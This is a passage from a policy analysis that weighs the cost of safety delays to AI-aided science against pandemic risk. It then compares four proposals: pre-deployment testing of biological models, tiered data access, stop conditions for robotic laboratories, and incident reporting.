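Here, ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Now suppose a safety check postpones the start of all this growth by six months. Scientists carry on at today's pace for half a year, and then output grows as before for the remaining nine and a half:

0.5 + (10 ÷ ln 2) × (2^0.95 − 1) ≈ 13.94 years of present output

The delay costs about 0.48 of a year's present output, or 3.3% of the decade's total. The check is worth this if:

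cut in the chance of a disaster × damage from the disaster > value of the lost research

If a year of research is worth $1 trillion, roughly what Americans spend on it, the delay costs about $480 billion. If an engineered or escaped pathogen would do $20 trillion of damage, the check is worth the delay only if it cuts the chance of that disaster over the decade by at least 2.4 percentage points, which would prevent about $480 billion of expected harm.

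| What the check delays | Other assumptions | Value of lost research | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research, by six months | As above | $480 billion | 2.4 percentage points |
| All research, by six months | Research is worth five times what it costs | $2.4 trillion | 12 percentage points |
| All research, by six months | AI raises output by only 20% over the decade | About $100 billion | 0.5 percentage points |
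| The riskiest 1% of research, by 90 days | As in the first row | $2.4 billion | 0.012 percentage points, or about 1 in 8,000 |

The case for a safety condition depends most on how much research it delays and for how long. On these figures, a six-month delay to all AI-aided science would have to cut the risk of a pandemic by 2.4 percentage points to be justified, and few checks could do that. A 90-day review of the riskiest 1% costs 200 times less, so a very small reduction in risk would justify it. People who believe that research is worth many times its cost, as many economists do, should object strongly to broad delays but can still support narrow ones.

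How well the check works matters as much as how large the danger is. If reviewers miss half of the dangerous projects, the original risk has to be twice as high to justify the same delay. Nobody can measure that risk directly. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* drew partly on surveys of forecasters, which is sensible for an event with so few precedents, but the answers will be uncertain.

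The model also covers only ten years. If output then levelled off at double today's, the total loss would be half a year's output at today's level. If output kept growing at the same rate, each later year would also lose about 3.4% of its output. And the calculation compares dollars, even though some of the people who would die waiting for a treatment are not the people a pandemic would kill.

### Four proposals

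#### Test models before they join a public platform

CSIS proposes that other countries' AI safety institutes help CAISI test biological design tools. Hopkins proposes that CAISI offer tests only for the few biological models that could increase the risk of a pandemic, because dozens of wide-ranging evaluations would be too expensive to sustain. Computing power alone is a poor way to choose which models to test. Evo 2, the largest biological model when Hopkins wrote, took 2.25 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But Hopkins argues that biological training data may give such models more worrying abilities in biology than frontier models have.

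Neither proposal would by itself bar a model that failed testing from the Genesis platform. The Energy Department runs the platform, so it could add that rule. Testing a handful of models would mainly take up the time of experts, who are scarce. Many of them work at NIST and CAISI, and CSIS warns that the administration has proposed cutting both budgets. None of the four governments appears to have made such a test a condition of joining a public science platform.

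#### Limit access to the most dangerous data

Some biological data, such as measurements of which genetic changes make a virus more transmissible, could help a model learn to design more dangerous pathogens. Hopkins wants CAISI to identify these datasets, and scientists to follow rules on access to them as a condition of federal funding or government-funded compute. Under one version, called Data Access Levels, anyone could download harmless data, researchers would prove their identity to get more sensitive data, and only accredited users could see the most dangerous data. GISAID, an international database of flu viruses, already checks that its users are legitimate. GovAI would apply the same principle to AI, and require anyone who wants to use the riskiest biological models to prove that they follow good biosafety practice.

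The government would have to pay for secure computers and for staff to vet users. Honest researchers would wait longer for data, particularly those at little-known institutions. The United States has adopted part of this approach. The plan for its National AI Research Resource includes an open tier and a secure one, and the Genesis Mission has promised to vet its users. But public documents do not show that the mission sorts biological data by how much the data could raise the risk of a pandemic.

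#### Set biosafety rules for autonomous laboratories

GovAI proposes physical containment standards for these laboratories, along with "stop conditions" under which an experiment must halt until someone has reviewed it. In the invented enzyme laboratory, the robots might stop if:

- a new design resembles a known toxin
- the AI asks for a chemical or organism that the approved plan did not include
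- a sensor detects a leak
- a product behaves very differently from the AI's prediction

The software for this should be cheap compared with the robots, but sealed rooms and air filters can be expensive, and every false alarm wastes laboratory time. Officials would do well to write the standards before NSF's 20 planned laboratories open, because adding containment to a finished building costs more than including it during construction.

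No government in this comparison has clearly adopted stop conditions, though the EU's planned calls, Beijing's promised standards and Britain's promised framework could all include them.

#### Make incident reporting a grant term

The United States already requires incident reporting for much of biology. Any institution with NIH support that works with engineered or synthetic DNA must report serious accidents and rule violations to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures to dangerous organisms immediately. NIH's draft policy would extend this duty to other biohazards. Institutions would no longer have to report minor incidents to NIH, but they would have to post every report on a public website. The consultation closed on 19 October 2026, and it is unclear when a final version will follow.

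Reporting is less burdensome than the other three proposals, though laboratories may be tempted to hide embarrassing mistakes to avoid publicity. GovAI wants a central register that also records near misses and covers work done with AI. NIH could start one by asking, on the standard reporting form it plans to require, whether an AI system chose or ran the experiment. The answers would begin to show whether AI is causing more accidents.
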